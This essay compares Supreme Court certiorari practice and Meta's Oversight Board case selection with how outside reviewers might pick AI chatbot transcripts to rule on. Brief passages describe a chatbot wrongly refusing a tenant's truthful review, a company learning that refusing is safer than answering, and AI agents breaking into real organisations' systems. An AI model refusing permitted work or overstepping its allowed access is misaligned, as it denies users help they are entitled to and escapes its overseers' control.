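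Most of the justices share the first reading of petitions through the memo pool. Their law clerks, young lawyers who usually serve for a year, divide up the petitions, and one clerk writes a memo on each for all the justices in the pool, summarising the case and recommending a grant or a denial. Clark and Kastellec explain in *The Supreme Court and Percolation in the Lower Courts* that clerks look closely at whether an alleged conflict between courts is real and which side each court took. The pool saves a great deal of reading, but one clerk's mistake can mislead several justices at once. Justices Alito and Gorsuch have stayed outside the pool and rely on their own clerks, which provides some check.

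A reviewer could have an AI system draft a one-page memo on each transcript. Shared errors would then be a bigger danger than at the Court, because one model might write every memo and make the same mistake in all of them. Transcripts that come close to selection would merit a second memo from a person who hasn't seen the first.

The Chief Justice next circulates a "discuss list" of petitions that seem worth discussing, and any justice can add to it. The Court denies the rest without discussion. The justices consider the listed petitions at private conferences, which they hold about two dozen times a term, according to SCOTUSblog's *Petitions*. Under the rule of four, four of the nine justices can take a case, although deciding it normally requires five. The justices usually hold a promising petition over for at least one more conference before granting it, so that the clerks have time to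 look for hidden defects.

On a review panel of seven, any member might be allowed to list a transcript for discussion and any three to put it on the docket, so a majority couldn't keep out a question it would rather avoid. But members might vote to hear the cases they expect to win. Clark and Kastellec cite evidence that justices do this and turn away cases they expect to lose. A panel also has more reason than the Court to reread some rejected candidates, because most transcripts, unlike most rejected petitions, will never have anyone arguing for them.

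Before they vote on a petition, the justices sometimes invite the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government at the Court, to say whether a dispute between other parties deserves review. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for October 5 contains such invitations in seven cases. The Solicitor General usually takes months to reply.

An external reviewer would naturally consult the AI company, which knows how often a question arises and how hard a new rule would be to train. But the company is always a party to disputes about its own model, while the Solicitor General often advises on lawsuits between other parties. The reviewer should therefore ask the company for facts that the reviewer can check, such as the number of similar refusals in a random sample. A tenants' union or a landlords' association could then say what difference a ruling would make.

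### Why an error is rarely enough

Showing that the lower court was wrong is usually not enough to get a hearing. The regional courts of appeals received 41,824 appeals in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Supreme Court. If they decided just 1 percent of those wrongly, correcting the errors would take about 420 hearings, nearly six times as many as the justices hold in a year. Almost every petitioner has also already had one appeal. Clark and Kastellec quote Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who said in 1949 that correcting lower courts' errors had never been the Court's primary concern.

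A conflict between circuits is different because no lower court can end it. In 2005, for example, the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, and the circuits disagreed about what that meant for appeals. Defendants with similar cases faced different standards on appeal, depending on where they had committed their crimes. A conflict is also good evidence that competent judges find a question hard, and one Supreme Court ruling settles it for every circuit.

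Among the cases that qualify, the justices still seem to look for important questions that they suspect the lower court got wrong. In the 2024 Term, the Court reversed or vacated 44 of the 59 judgments it reviewed on certiorari with a full opinion, according to *The Statistics*.

The argument for passing over individual errors is weaker for AI outputs. Before a case reaches the Supreme Court, at least one appeals court has normally reviewed it. When a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deposit deadline, probably nobody has checked the answer. A reviewer can reasonably decline to rule on that error only if somebody else will correct it, for instance after a short review.

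Conflict between AI outputs is also harder to interpret than conflict between courts. When two circuits disagree, each has published its reasons and will apply its own answer to the next case. A chatbot that writes one tenant's review and refuses another's may have no settled answer. If the company's policy makes clear which answer to train, the company can remove the inconsistency by further training, without a ruling.

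### Cues that raise the chance of a grant

Justices and clerks have thousands of petitions to sort, so they look for quick signs of importance. In *Organized Interests and Agenda Setting in the U.S. Supreme Court* (1988), Gregory Caldeira and John Wright tested one such sign, the amicus brief. This is a written argument from someone who isn't a party to the case, often an industry association or a campaign group. They recorded which petitions from the 1982 Term had attracted amicus briefs before the justices voted, and estimated how the briefs affected the chance that the Court would hear a case, holding constant other influences such as conflict between courts.

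When a case involved a real conflict or the federal government was the petitioner, one brief supporting review raised the likelihood of full review by 40 to 50 percent. Briefs opposing review also raised the likelihood, presumably because a group that pays to oppose a hearing shows that the case matters. But the study was observational, and groups may file in cases they already expect the Court to take. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it.

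The lawyer's identity is another cue. Supreme Court Report's *The Counsel Table* covers paid petitions from the 2017 to 2025 Terms. The Court granted 47 of the 90 cases filed by Elizabeth Prelogar, a former Solicitor General, and 26 of the 118 filed by Paul Clement, a prominent private advocate, compared with a base rate of about 4 percent for paid petitions. These lawyers may be more persuasive, but they also choose their cases carefully, so much of the sorting happens before they file. Government status alone isn't enough. Mithun Mansinghani, also listed in the table as a government lawyer, had only 2 grants in 56 cases.

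Cues can also come from the lower court. Lindquist, Haire and Songer (2007), in *Supreme Court Auditing of the US Courts of Appeals*, found that the Court's choice of decisions to review responds to how often a circuit's judges dissent and how often it has overturned that circuit.

For transcripts, comparable cues might be disagreement among the company's own reviewers, or a nomination from a tester whose earlier nominations led to useful rulings. The number of nominations would be a poor cue. An amicus brief is informative partly because a group spends money and stakes some of its credibility to file one, whereas an AI system can cheaply write a thousand plausible nominations. Each nominator's track record would be harder to fake, but using it would disadvantage newcomers, so the reviewer should read some of their nominations regardless.

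### Good and bad vehicles

Lawyers call a case a good vehicle if it cleanly presents the question they want settled. A case can raise an important question and still be a bad vehicle. Mondaq's *Certiorari Practice* describes several defects in petitions from state courts. The petitioner may have failed to raise the federal question earlier, or the judgment may not be final. The state court may also have had a separate reason under state law for its decision, so the outcome would stand whatever the justices said about federal law.

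Oregon has put much of this in writing for its own supreme court. *Chapter 9 · Petition for Review in Supreme Court* lists criteria that include whether the issue arises often, how many people the decision affects, and whether the party properly preserved the point for appeal.

The same defects appear in transcripts. If the tenant had also asked for the landlord's home address, the chatbot would have had a separate reason to refuse, so a ruling about truthful criticism might not have changed the result. If the tenant had never said that the complaints were true, the chatbot could not have taken that into account. And if the conversation had ended with a question from the chatbot, there would be no final answer to judge.

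The Court sometimes discovers a defect in a case only after it has granted review. It can then dismiss the case as "improvidently granted", which leaves the lower court's decision in place. This happened three times in the 2024 Term. In one of these cases, *Laboratory Corp. v. Davis*, blind patients had sued over check-in kiosks that they couldn't use. The justices had agreed to decide whether a class action may include people who suffered no injury. The plaintiffs argued that the company had appealed an order that the trial court had since replaced. After full briefing and argument, the Court dismissed the case without explanation, leaving the question open.

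The Court's choice of case can also determine which question it answers. In October 2026 the Court took a case about the Trump administration's refusal of bond hearings to noncitizens who were never lawfully admitted, some of whom have lived in the country for decades. The government had recommended a different case. Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, notes that in the case it chose, the Court would decide only whether the policy fits the statute, not whether it violates the Constitution. Vladeck offers two opposite explanations. The justices might expect to rule against the government on the statute and so not need to reach the constitutional question, or they might want to rule for the government without deciding that question yet.

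External reviewers, unlike judges, can delete the request for the home address, rerun the prompt and see whether the chatbot still refuses. That gives them a much cleaner vehicle in a few minutes, although the ruling should identify it as an edited copy. If the company has already replaced the model, a rerun can't establish why the original refused. A reviewer should still be willing to drop a case after choosing it, and should publish the reason so that the next nominator can avoid the same defect.

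### Waiting for other courts to try

The justices often turn down a question because few lower courts have considered it. They call the process of letting those courts work on it first "percolation". Clark and Kastellec treat deciding when to step in as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone must choose when to stop gathering information and act.

In their model, the Supreme Court must choose between legal rules A and B and doesn't know which is better. Lower courts decide the question one after another, and each picks the worse rule with probability λ. Suppose the justices put the probability that A is better at v. If the error rate is the same for both rules and another court chooses A, Bayes' rule raises that probability to

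v(1 − λ) / [v(1 − λ) + (1 − v)λ]

The Court loses k for each further decision it waits for, because the country still has no national rule, and an additional c if the lower courts are in conflict during that time. It has to weigh these losses against L, the loss from choosing the wrong rule. If the Court stops and chooses A, its expected loss is (1 − v)L plus what it has already lost by waiting.

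For example, suppose λ is 0.3, L is 100, k + c is 6, and the justices start with no preference. The first lower court chooses A and the second chooses B, which returns v to 50 percent. If the justices ruled now, their expected loss would be 50. After one more lower court decision, they would be 70 percent sure of one rule or the other, and their expected loss would fall to 30. That reduction of 20 is larger than k + c, so they should wait.

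Suppose that three courts choose A before a fourth chooses B. The probability that A is better is about 85 percent, and the expected loss from choosing it is about 15. A fifth decision would move the probability to either 93 or 70 percent, but the justices would choose A in both cases. Only three more decisions in a row for B would change their minds, and the chance of that is about 8 percent, so they should step in at once.

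Conflict is therefore a reason to wait if it appears early but to act if it appears late. Clark and Kastellec's simulations, which allowed for up to ten lower-court decisions, showed the same pattern. They also showed that waiting is most useful when lower courts are moderately reliable. If the courts are almost always right, one decision is enough, and if they do little better than chance, even ten decisions won't help much.

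Clark and Kastellec tested the prediction about timing on 336 conflicts that the Supreme Court resolved between 1985 and 1995, involving 1,500 lower-court decisions. The Court stepped in immediately 46 percent of the time when the conflict appeared with the second decision, and 71 percent of the time when it appeared with the seventh. On average, 4.5 lower courts had ruled before the justices took the question.

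These data fit the model but confirm little of it. They include only conflicts that the Court eventually resolved, so they can't show how many it left unresolved. The 71 percent figure is less certain because few conflicts first appeared late. A question that has reached seven circuits may also be more important than one that has reached two, and the Court might act faster for that reason.

A reviewer could let the company's staff, or a set of AI judges, decide similar transcripts before taking one for the docket. But lower courts publish reasoned opinions, while an AI output may contain no reasoning about the policy. Clark and Kastellec's model also assumes that each court decides independently. AI judges often share mistakes, as they did in Koomullil's study, so ten matching verdicts may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. Verdicts that go against a judge's usual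 leaning deserve more weight. In a version of the model where courts have known preferences, a decision against a court's known preferences is more informative than one that fits them. The same should hold if an AI judge that normally favours refusals judges the tenant's refusal to be wrong.

Waiting also does more harm when companies replace their models within months. If a question concerns an odd habit of one model that the company will retire in six months, a three-month delay uses up half the time in which a ruling could help. A question about the policy can wait longer, since a rule on criticism of private individuals will probably outlast several models.

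### Doubts about the value of waiting

Coenen and Davis (2021), in *Percolation's Value*, doubt that the Supreme Court should delay a question it already intends to decide. While the Court waits, people litigate the same point repeatedly, and their rights differ by region. The delay is supposed to give the justices better information, but Coenen and Davis argue that the Court could get much of it anyway. Once it takes an important case, the parties, outside groups and scholars supply most of the arguments that further lower-court opinions would have contained.

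Judges have long disagreed about the value of percolation. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought it could produce a better-informed and more lasting decision. William Rehnquist wrote in 1986, the year he became Chief Justice, that it made "very little sense in the legal world in which we live". Coenen and Davis accept that it sometimes helps, for example when the Court would otherwise have trouble obtaining the information, but they reject any general presumption in its favour.

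They suggest that when the Court postpones a question, it should state what it hopes to learn and later report whether it did. They also propose a quicker substitute, in which the Court would take the case and, while it is pending, ask several lower courts for their views on the question.

That substitute would work better for AI transcripts than for courts. A reviewer could give the tenant's transcript to five separate groups of readers and ask each for a verdict and written reasons within a week. This would supply the independent reasoning that AI outputs lack, without the company having to give users inconsistent answers for months. But it wouldn't show how a rule works in practice, which circuits learn by applying different rules. To learn that, the company would have to try two versions of the policy on real conversations.

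### Quick reversals and returned cases

The Supreme Court decides some of the cases it accepts by summary reversal, which overturns a lower court's decision without full briefing or oral argument, usually in a short unsigned opinion. In *Reviewing Fast or Slow*, Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni (2025) model how summary reversal affects lower courts. They build on models of strategic auditing, in which a higher court selects cases to keep lower courts compliant.

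In the model, the higher court sees how the lower court ruled but not the facts of the case. It can use resources on a full review to learn the facts, or reverse without a review, which takes no resources. The lower court dislikes being reversed, and the higher court doesn't know whether the lower court shares its views. The threat of reversal without a review makes a lower court with different views more obedient.

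The power of summary reversal can also make a lower court that shares the higher court's views decide wrongly. Suppose the higher court usually sides with the police in disputes over searches. A lower court that agrees with it hears a case about a search just intrusive enough that both courts would call it unreasonable if they knew the facts. If the lower court rules the search unreasonable, its ruling will look suspicious and may be reversed, so it approves the search. Hirsch and colleagues call this pandering. They show that the higher court can end up worse off for having this power, because it can't commit to using it sparingly.

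A short review is the nearest equivalent for transcripts, and if reviewers worked from summaries, the company could start pandering to them. Suppose reviewers regularly marked answers about dangerous drug doses as violations without reading far enough to see that the user was a nurse treating an overdose. The company would learn that refusing was safer, even where its policy called for an answer. Chatbot conversations mostly avoid this problem because they are usually short enough for reviewers to read in full before correcting them. An agent's transcript may run to millions of words, so reviewers would be much more tempted to decide from a summary.

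The Court can also handle a petition with little work by granting it, vacating the judgment and sending the case back for a new decision in light of a recent ruling. On October 5, 2026, it did this with seven petitions. Three of them, from three different circuits, went back because of one decision, *Hunter v. United States*. The justices left the lower courts to work out how *Hunter* applied to each defendant, and those courts might still reach the same result as before.

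After a ruling on the tenant's review, the reviewer could likewise return every pending complaint about criticism of surgeons, former employers and other named people to the company, which would apply the new reasoning and report each result. The company could rerun thousands of conversations in a day, whereas a court of appeals may need months for one case. But a lower court gives a written explanation when it decides a case again, and a rerun wouldn't produce one, so the reviewer should ask for reasons wherever the answer stays the same. Some complaints will raise a question that the ruling didn't settle, and those can go back on the list for the next docket.

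## How Meta's Oversight Board selects cases and what followed

Meta's Oversight Board resembles an AI reviewer more closely than the Supreme Court does, because it reviews a company instead of other courts and nearly all of its candidate cases are complaints from ordinary users. It is the longest-running example of an outside body that rules on individual outputs of a company's system, in this case Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The timeline in the Board's *How we do our work* starts with its first cases in December 2020. A month later, the Board published five decisions, four of them against Meta.

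### From an appeal to a panel

A user can go to the Board only after losing an appeal to Meta. The June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) cover people whose posts Meta removed and people who reported a post that Meta left up. If the post is eligible, Meta gives the user a reference number, and the user has 15 days to apply. Users can explain why Meta was wrong, why the Board should hear the case and how the decision could affect others. The last point gives users a reason to consider more than their own post, as Rule 10 does for lawyers at the Supreme Court.

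Many disputes are ineligible for review by the Board. The bylaws exclude private messages, spam and Marketplace listings, as well as decisions about intellectual property and those Meta made to comply with the law. An appellant also needs an active Facebook or Instagram account, so people whose only account Meta has disabled cannot appeal to the Board.

Meta can refer cases itself, including types of content that users can't appeal. It has committed to referring cases that are both significant and difficult. A significant case has real-world effects that are severe, widespread or important to public debate. A difficult case raises a question about the policy or its enforcement and has strong arguments on both sides. The Board can refuse any referral. The test for difficulty would suit AI transcripts well, since it would include the tenant's refused review and exclude the wrong deposit deadline.

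The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) describes how the Board selects cases from appeals and referrals. Staff filter the submissions, read those that pass, and give a committee of Board members a longlist, with statistics on the cases they left out. The committee cuts this to a shortlist. Meta's lawyers check the shortlist and may strike out ineligible cases, such as those where a decision could expose Meta to criminal liability. The committee discusses the remaining cases and chooses by consensus if possible, or otherwise by majority vote.

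The rulebook isn't binding, and the newer bylaws differ from it in places. For example, committee members now normally serve for a year instead of three months, and a majority of the full Board can override their choices.

A panel of five members then decides each standard case, and at least one must come from the region that the post mainly affects. The Board assigns members at random as far as availability allows, so a committee member who picks a case in the hope of a particular result can't count on being on the panel. This separates choosing cases from deciding them more than the Supreme Court's process does, because a justice who votes to hear a case also votes on its outcome.

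A user could wait about 200 days for a wrongly removed post to reappear. The user has 15 days to appeal, the committee has up to 90 days to select the case, the panel aims to decide within 90 days of the announcement, and Meta has a week to comply.

### Standard, summary and expedited decisions

The Oversight Board has used three tracks since it changed its rules in February 2023. Its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes all three as binding on Meta.

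| Track | When the Board uses it | Time limit in the bylaws | Decisions in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A full review, with recommendations | Aim of 90 days after announcement | 32 |
| Summary | Meta reverses itself after the Board picks out the case | None | 31 |
| Expedited | Urgent real-world consequences | 30 days | 2 |

Almost half of the decisions in 2024 therefore concerned errors that Meta admitted as soon as the Board pointed them out. The summary track lets the Board publish a decision on such a case anyway. A similar rule would let a reviewer of AI outputs explain publicly what went wrong even after a company had settled the complaint to avoid a ruling. But a summary decision is a weaker guide for later cases, because nobody has argued the other side.

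The Board's co-chairs decide whether to accept Meta's requests to expedite a case. They can also expedite one themselves, but only if Meta consents. An external reviewer of AI outputs should not need the company's consent, because a company has little reason to hurry a case that embarrasses it.

### The published criteria and their conflicts

The Oversight Board's *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) puts precedential impact first: a decision should shape Meta's policies and how it enforces them. Cases should also matter to public debate and affect a substantial number of people. The selected cases as a group should be diverse in geography and language and reflect the concerns of people who use Meta's platforms or are affected by them. The document adds seven strategic priorities, including elections, armed conflict and hate speech, which the Board announced in October 2022.

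The general criteria from March 2024 still seem current, but the priorities have changed. The Oversight Board's *Strategic Priorities* now includes the rights and interests of young people. "Treating users fairly", which covered notice, penalties and appeals, is no longer a separate heading. The priority about governments' use of Meta's platforms is now about government pressure on those platforms. Anyone framing an appeal around the priorities should use the newer list.

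The criteria can conflict. A post in a language with few speakers adds to linguistic diversity but probably affects fewer people. Public importance can also conflict with value as a precedent. The Board's 2021 case on Donald Trump's suspension was very important to public debate, but very few users are in a position similar to a US president's. The Board still made a more general point by criticising Meta for making the suspension "indefinite", a penalty that could be unfair to any user.

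Fixed priorities can also draw the Board's attention away from what users complain about. Restricted goods and services, such as drugs and weapons, accounted for 7.4 percent of users' appeals to restore posts in 2024, yet none of the seven priorities mentions them.

The Board doesn't publish weights for its criteria. The committee needs some freedom, because a points system would probably fill the docket with cases that score fairly well on everything but settle little. But outsiders can justify almost any choice afterward by citing whichever criterion fits. A reviewer of AI outputs could reduce this problem by stating, when it announces each case, which criterion decided the choice and which one it set aside.

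### From 558,235 appeals to 65 decisions

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the latest full-year figures. The Board received 558,235 appeals, a third more than in 2023, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. The ratio is approximate because some decisions will have concerned appeals from earlier years. Meta referred only eight of the cases. By comparison, the Supreme Court gave full review to about one petition in 59 in its 2024 Term.

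The annual report doesn't say how many cases were on the longlist or the shortlist, or how many Meta's lawyers excluded, although the rulebook requires staff to keep statistics on those exclusions. Without these figures, an outsider can't tell whether the committee rejected a subject or never saw it.

Reading time doesn't fully explain why the Board filters so heavily. At one minute each, reading all the appeals would take about 9,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people, ignoring language difficulties. The Board could not write half a million reasoned decisions, but it could certainly read a random sample of the appeals its filter rejects and publish what it finds.

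A body that aims to correct individual errors can handle more disputes. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes from people and organisations in the European Union in the year to March 2026, more than half of them eligible. Where the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. This suggests that many users had good grounds for their disputes, but it isn't the platforms' error rate, because users chose what to dispute.

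### Who and what the docket leaves out

Appeals come disproportionately from rich countries. The table shows the share of 2024 cases that users assigned to each region, and how many of 65 decisions each region would get if the Board followed those shares.

| Region | Share of appeals | Decisions in a proportional docket of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 33% | 21 |
| Europe | 25% | 16 |
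| Asia Pacific and Oceania | 14% | 9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 12% | 8 |
| Central and South Asia | 7% | 5 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 6% | 4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3% | 2 |

Only 7 percent of appeals came from Central and South Asia, although India has more Facebook users than any other country. If the Board chose cases in proportion to appeals, it would repeat their bias, so it has good reason to seek geographic diversity.

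It is harder to establish whether the Board achieves that diversity. The annual report breaks down appeals by region, but not decisions. In *Algorithms, appeals, and avenues*, Chala tried to map the decisions and found that the Board's records were consistent on topics and outcomes but uneven on jurisdiction. The data needed more work before they could support a comparison between regions. Until somebody finishes that comparison, claims that the Board favours or neglects a region rest mostly on selected examples. Chala also wants to test whether misinformation cases have become more or less common on the docket since Meta removed fact-checking labels.

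Eligibility rules have probably shaped the docket more than the committee's preferences have. For its first five years, the Board could not hear cases about disabled accounts. mr-branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), summarizing the Board's five-year report, describes these as a source of "ongoing frustration" for users. The committee could not have made up for this gap by choosing different posts. The Board published its first ruling on an account ban on June 4, 2026. MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the Board called for a fair appeals process and more transparency.

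On December 2 the Board took another account case. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), Meta had disabled an Instagram account whose name contained a racial slur and whose profile picture showed fascist and authoritarian leaders from Romania's past. The case is unusual enough to attract attention, but a ruling on a ban for a more ordinary reason might help more users understand when Meta can disable their accounts.

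### One slogan, from selection to measured effect

In January 2023 the Board ruled on Meta's removal of a post with the Persian slogan "marg bar Khamenei", directed at Iran's supreme leader at the time. The slogan literally means "death to Khamenei", but the Board read it in context as "down with Khamenei" and called it "a rhetorical, political slogan, not a credible threat", as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Facebook, Instagram to Allow Posts Citing 'Death to Khamenei' Slogan*.

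The case met almost all of the criteria. It concerned protests and women's rights, and many Iranians were using the slogan. It was also narrow, involving only one phrase and the rule against violence and incitement. Meta could exempt newsworthy posts from its rules, but the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* decision notes that Meta had done so only 68 times worldwide in the year to June 2022. Protesters could hardly rely on such a rare exemption, so the reviewers needed a different instruction.

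The Board recommended that Meta tell its reviewers the slogan doesn't break the rule in the context of protests in Iran, and reverse the penalties on users whose posts it had wrongly removed. Meta agreed to do both. According to *Empowering political speech during protests*, the Board then used CrowdTangle, a research tool Meta has since retired, to compare the number of posts with the slogan before and after the change, and found a 29 percent rise on Instagram. The comparison also covered Facebook, but this figure is for Instagram only.

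Meta may have removed fewer posts, as the Board intended. But people may also have posted the slogan more often, either because news of the ruling encouraged them or because the protests had grown. Protests spread across Iran in September 2022, and their intensity varied widely over the following months. A simple comparison of two periods can't separate these causes.

Some arithmetic shows what would have to be true for the change in enforcement to explain the whole rise. If people posted the slogan at a constant rate, Meta must have been removing at least 22 percent of those posts before the ruling:

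1 − 1/1.29 = 0.225

Meta could check this against its records. If it had been removing only 5 percent of the posts, ending all removals would have increased the number left up by about 5 percent, and most of the rise would need another explanation.

A comparison phrase would also help. If posts with another protest slogan, which Meta had always allowed, rose by 20 percent over the same period, the ruling would account for a rise of about 7.5 percent (1.29 divided by 1.20). This assumes that the two slogans would otherwise have followed the same trend.

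The Board's estimate for the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", has the same weakness. Meta had removed more content for this word than for any other because it treated "shaheed" as praise when people applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous people. The Board's data team found that the daily number of posts with the word and over 50,000 views was 19.5 percent higher after Meta relaxed the rule. The team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, and the wars in the Middle East could have changed how often people wrote about martyrs between those periods.

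A more direct measure exists for a 2022 case about a video of a sexual assault in India. The Board recommended an exception for posts that raise awareness of such abuse, and over three months from December 2024 Meta identified more than 15,000 posts that met the new criteria. This count doesn't depend on how much people were posting. Meta would have removed some of these posts under the old rule, and the count would be more useful if Meta had published how many.

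### How far a ruling reaches

A decision binds Meta on the post in question, unless complying would break the law. The bylaws also require Meta to look for identical content "with parallel context" still on its platforms, and to treat it the same way if Meta determines that it has the technical and operational capacity. Meta promises on its website to do this "when feasible".

This duty is narrow. Meta decides what is feasible, and read literally, the duty doesn't cover copies that Meta has already taken down, which are the ones that matter when the Board overturns a removal. A post with the same slogan but a different picture might not count as identical. For similar posts, Meta promises only that the Board's decisions will inform its policies.

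Most of the effect on other people's posts therefore has to come from recommendations, which don't bind Meta. In the Iranian case, the binding decision covered a single post, while the recommendation changed how reviewers handled all the others. A clause about identical content would be nearly useless for AI outputs, since two users almost never have the same conversation. An AI company would have to accept some duty to apply the reasons for a ruling to other outputs, and the reviewer would need a way to test whether the company was doing so.

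Some of the Board's broadest effects began without an appeal. The change on "shaheed" came from a policy advisory opinion, in which the Board answers a general question from Meta. An earlier opinion on private residential information led Meta to let users avoid a penalty for a first offence by completing a short lesson. Nearly 3 million people started a lesson within three months of the option's launch in 2025. A reviewer who relied only on complaints would miss questions like these, but a drawback is that Meta decides which ones to ask.

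### Counting recommendations

The 2024 annual report gives the status of the Board's recommendations as of August 18, 2025. Its headline is that 74 percent of 317 recommendations are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". The detailed count is less flattering:

| Status | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
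| Meta has reported progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports that it has acted or already did so, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left out or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

The first four rows add up to 243 of 315 recommendations, or 77 percent, and the report doesn't explain why its headline figure is lower. The gap between that 77 percent and the 34 percent for which published information shows at least partial implementation is more important. Yoshino and Lemos say that Meta has adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations in whole or in part. Their figure is close to the Board's headline figure, which includes work in progress and work that Meta says it was doing anyway.

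Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) refers to 326 recommendations that the company had responded to by the end of 2025. Four more months of work probably explain most of the difference from 317. Meta can also report what it has done without meeting the Board's standard of published proof, so the table puts 47 recommendations in a separate row.

Meta sometimes tracks several recommendations together. In an appendix to its report, Meta notes that the Board made similar recommendations in cases about an Al Jazeera post, a drill rap song and the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan, and that it tracks them all under the last one. A single action could therefore complete three recommendations. The repetition also suggests that the Board spent part of three decisions on one unresolved problem. The digital rights group SMEX (2026) made a related complaint in its submission on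 account bans, urging Meta to fully implement several earlier recommendations on penalties.

Neither count measures how much a recommendation matters. Meta's labels for AI-generated content, which followed a case about an altered video of President Biden, appeared on more than 360 million items that Facebook users viewed in 29 days. The recommendation from that case counts the same in the total as one that changed a sentence in a help page.

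### Objections to the Board's selection

Meta is involved in every stage of case selection. It decides which posts are eligible, built the software staff use to sort the cases, reviews the shortlist and funds the Board. Its influence has some limits. The bylaws list the legal grounds for striking out a case, the trustees who hold Meta's money can't interfere in decisions, and Meta can't remove a power the Board has under the article on Meta's duties unless two-thirds of the Board's members agree. But the rules on users' appeals are in a different article, which Meta may amend after consulting the Board and with the consent of the trust's managers. The Board could more easily address suspicion about the shortlist by publishing how many cases Meta's lawyers strike out and on what grounds.

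Critics also often object that the Board decides very few cases. Its defenders usually reply that it was never meant to correct errors in bulk, and Meta describes it as a deliberative body for the most difficult and significant cases. This defence is partly persuasive, but it would be stronger if a larger share of the Board's recommendations had led to changes that outsiders could verify, because a user whose appeal the Board does not hear benefits only if Meta changes its rules or practices.

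Access to information was an early concern. In *Facebook Oversight Board Makes First Decisions, But System Remains Flawed*, Access Now welcomed the Board's criticism of Facebook's lack of transparency in January 2021 but considered the system flawed. The Board has since obtained data on the effects of its recommendations, and it invites public comments before deciding cases. But Meta can still refuse a panel's request for information it considers unnecessary for the decision or too sensitive to share.

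Because the Board rules on past disputes, it also ends up reacting to policies that Meta has already changed. In early 2025 Meta overhauled its moderation, limiting its automated searches to serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. In April the Board published a group of decisions and made 17 recommendations about the overhaul, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). It asked Meta to assess whether the changes could have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis. By then the new rules had been in force for about three months, but the recommendations let the Board address the overhaul as well as the posts it was deciding on.

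## Choosing between typical and emblematic cases

The Persian slogan case was a natural choice for the Oversight Board because many people were using the phrase and the dispute depended on a single rule. But it was not a typical appeal. Some legal scholars think striking cases lead to bad rules because they give rule-writers a false picture of the ordinary cases the rules will govern.

The choice between a typical and an emblematic case is among transcripts that raise the same question. A transcript typical of the whole pool, such as a request for a cake recipe, doesn't need a ruling. If 3,000 of a million conversations involve a refusal to criticise a named private person, the reviewer can rule on a typical one, which resembles most of the 3,000, or on the emblematic one, which presents the question best.

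### What each kind of case offers

Suppose the reviewer reads 100 of those refusals, drawn at random, and finds that most of the users were angry, gave few details and never mentioned whether their complaints were true. The tenant, by contrast, described a particular boiler and deposit and insisted that every word was accurate. If the reviewer ruled that the chatbot should have helped the tenant because the criticism was truthful, the company would still not know how the chatbot should respond to the other users. To rule on an ordinary refusal, the reviewer would have to explain how the chatbot should respond when it can't tell what is true, and that answer would apply to most of the 3,000.

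A typical case is also hard for a company to dismiss as an outlier. Its facts are messy in the same ways that future conversations will be, so reasons that work for it have a fair chance of working in those conversations too.

The argument for emblematic cases also starts from the messiness of ordinary transcripts. An ordinary transcript often contains a detail, such as a possible threat or half an address, that gives the reviewer another reason to uphold the refusal and so avoid the question the case was meant to settle. A clean case has no such detail. It is also easier to remember, which matters if hundreds of employees and contractors are to apply the ruling by comparing new conversations with the case.

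Some important questions have no typical case. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems, and none of the four is typical. A reviewer who wants to settle whether an agent may treat a lack of stated limits as permission has to work from those incidents.

### How a vivid case can mislead

Common-law judges make rules while deciding individual disputes. Lawyers have traditionally considered this a strength because the judge can see how a rule would affect real people. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, Schauer argues that it may be a weakness.

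A rule covers many future cases, so a judge who writes one needs some idea of what they will look like. But the judge sees the present case in full detail and the future ones hardly at all. Psychologists have found that people judge how common something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, which they call the availability heuristic. Someone who buys insurance a week after a hurricane will tend to overestimate the chance of another in the next ten years. Schauer argues that a judge will likewise tend to overestimate how closely future cases will resemble the present one.

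Anchoring and framing also make this worse. With anchoring, the judge imagines other cases by starting from the first one, and people adjust too little from a starting point even after a warning. With framing, the striking features of the first case determine what the judge looks for in later ones. The judge must also decide the dispute, and will be drawn to the rule that most directly gives these parties the right result.

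One might object that a real case also provides useful information. Schauer answers that a hurricane last week also provides useful information about risk, but people still misjudge that risk on balance. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the experiments Schauer cites measured people's estimates and choices and did not compare rules written with and without a case at hand.

The main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An official in Montgomery, Alabama, sued the newspaper over an advertisement by civil rights leaders that contained minor errors, and a jury awarded $500,000. The Supreme Court protected the newspaper with a rule that made it very hard for any public official to win a libel suit. No other country adopted that rule in the next forty years. Schauer claims that the same justices would have written a different rule if they had not had this case before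 them, though he doesn't claim that the rule is wrong.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an expert witness blamed a tyre's failure on its design, although the tyre was bald and had been badly repaired several times. In Schauer's view, the Court wrote a rule for expert evidence that suits bogus experts, without knowing how common they are.

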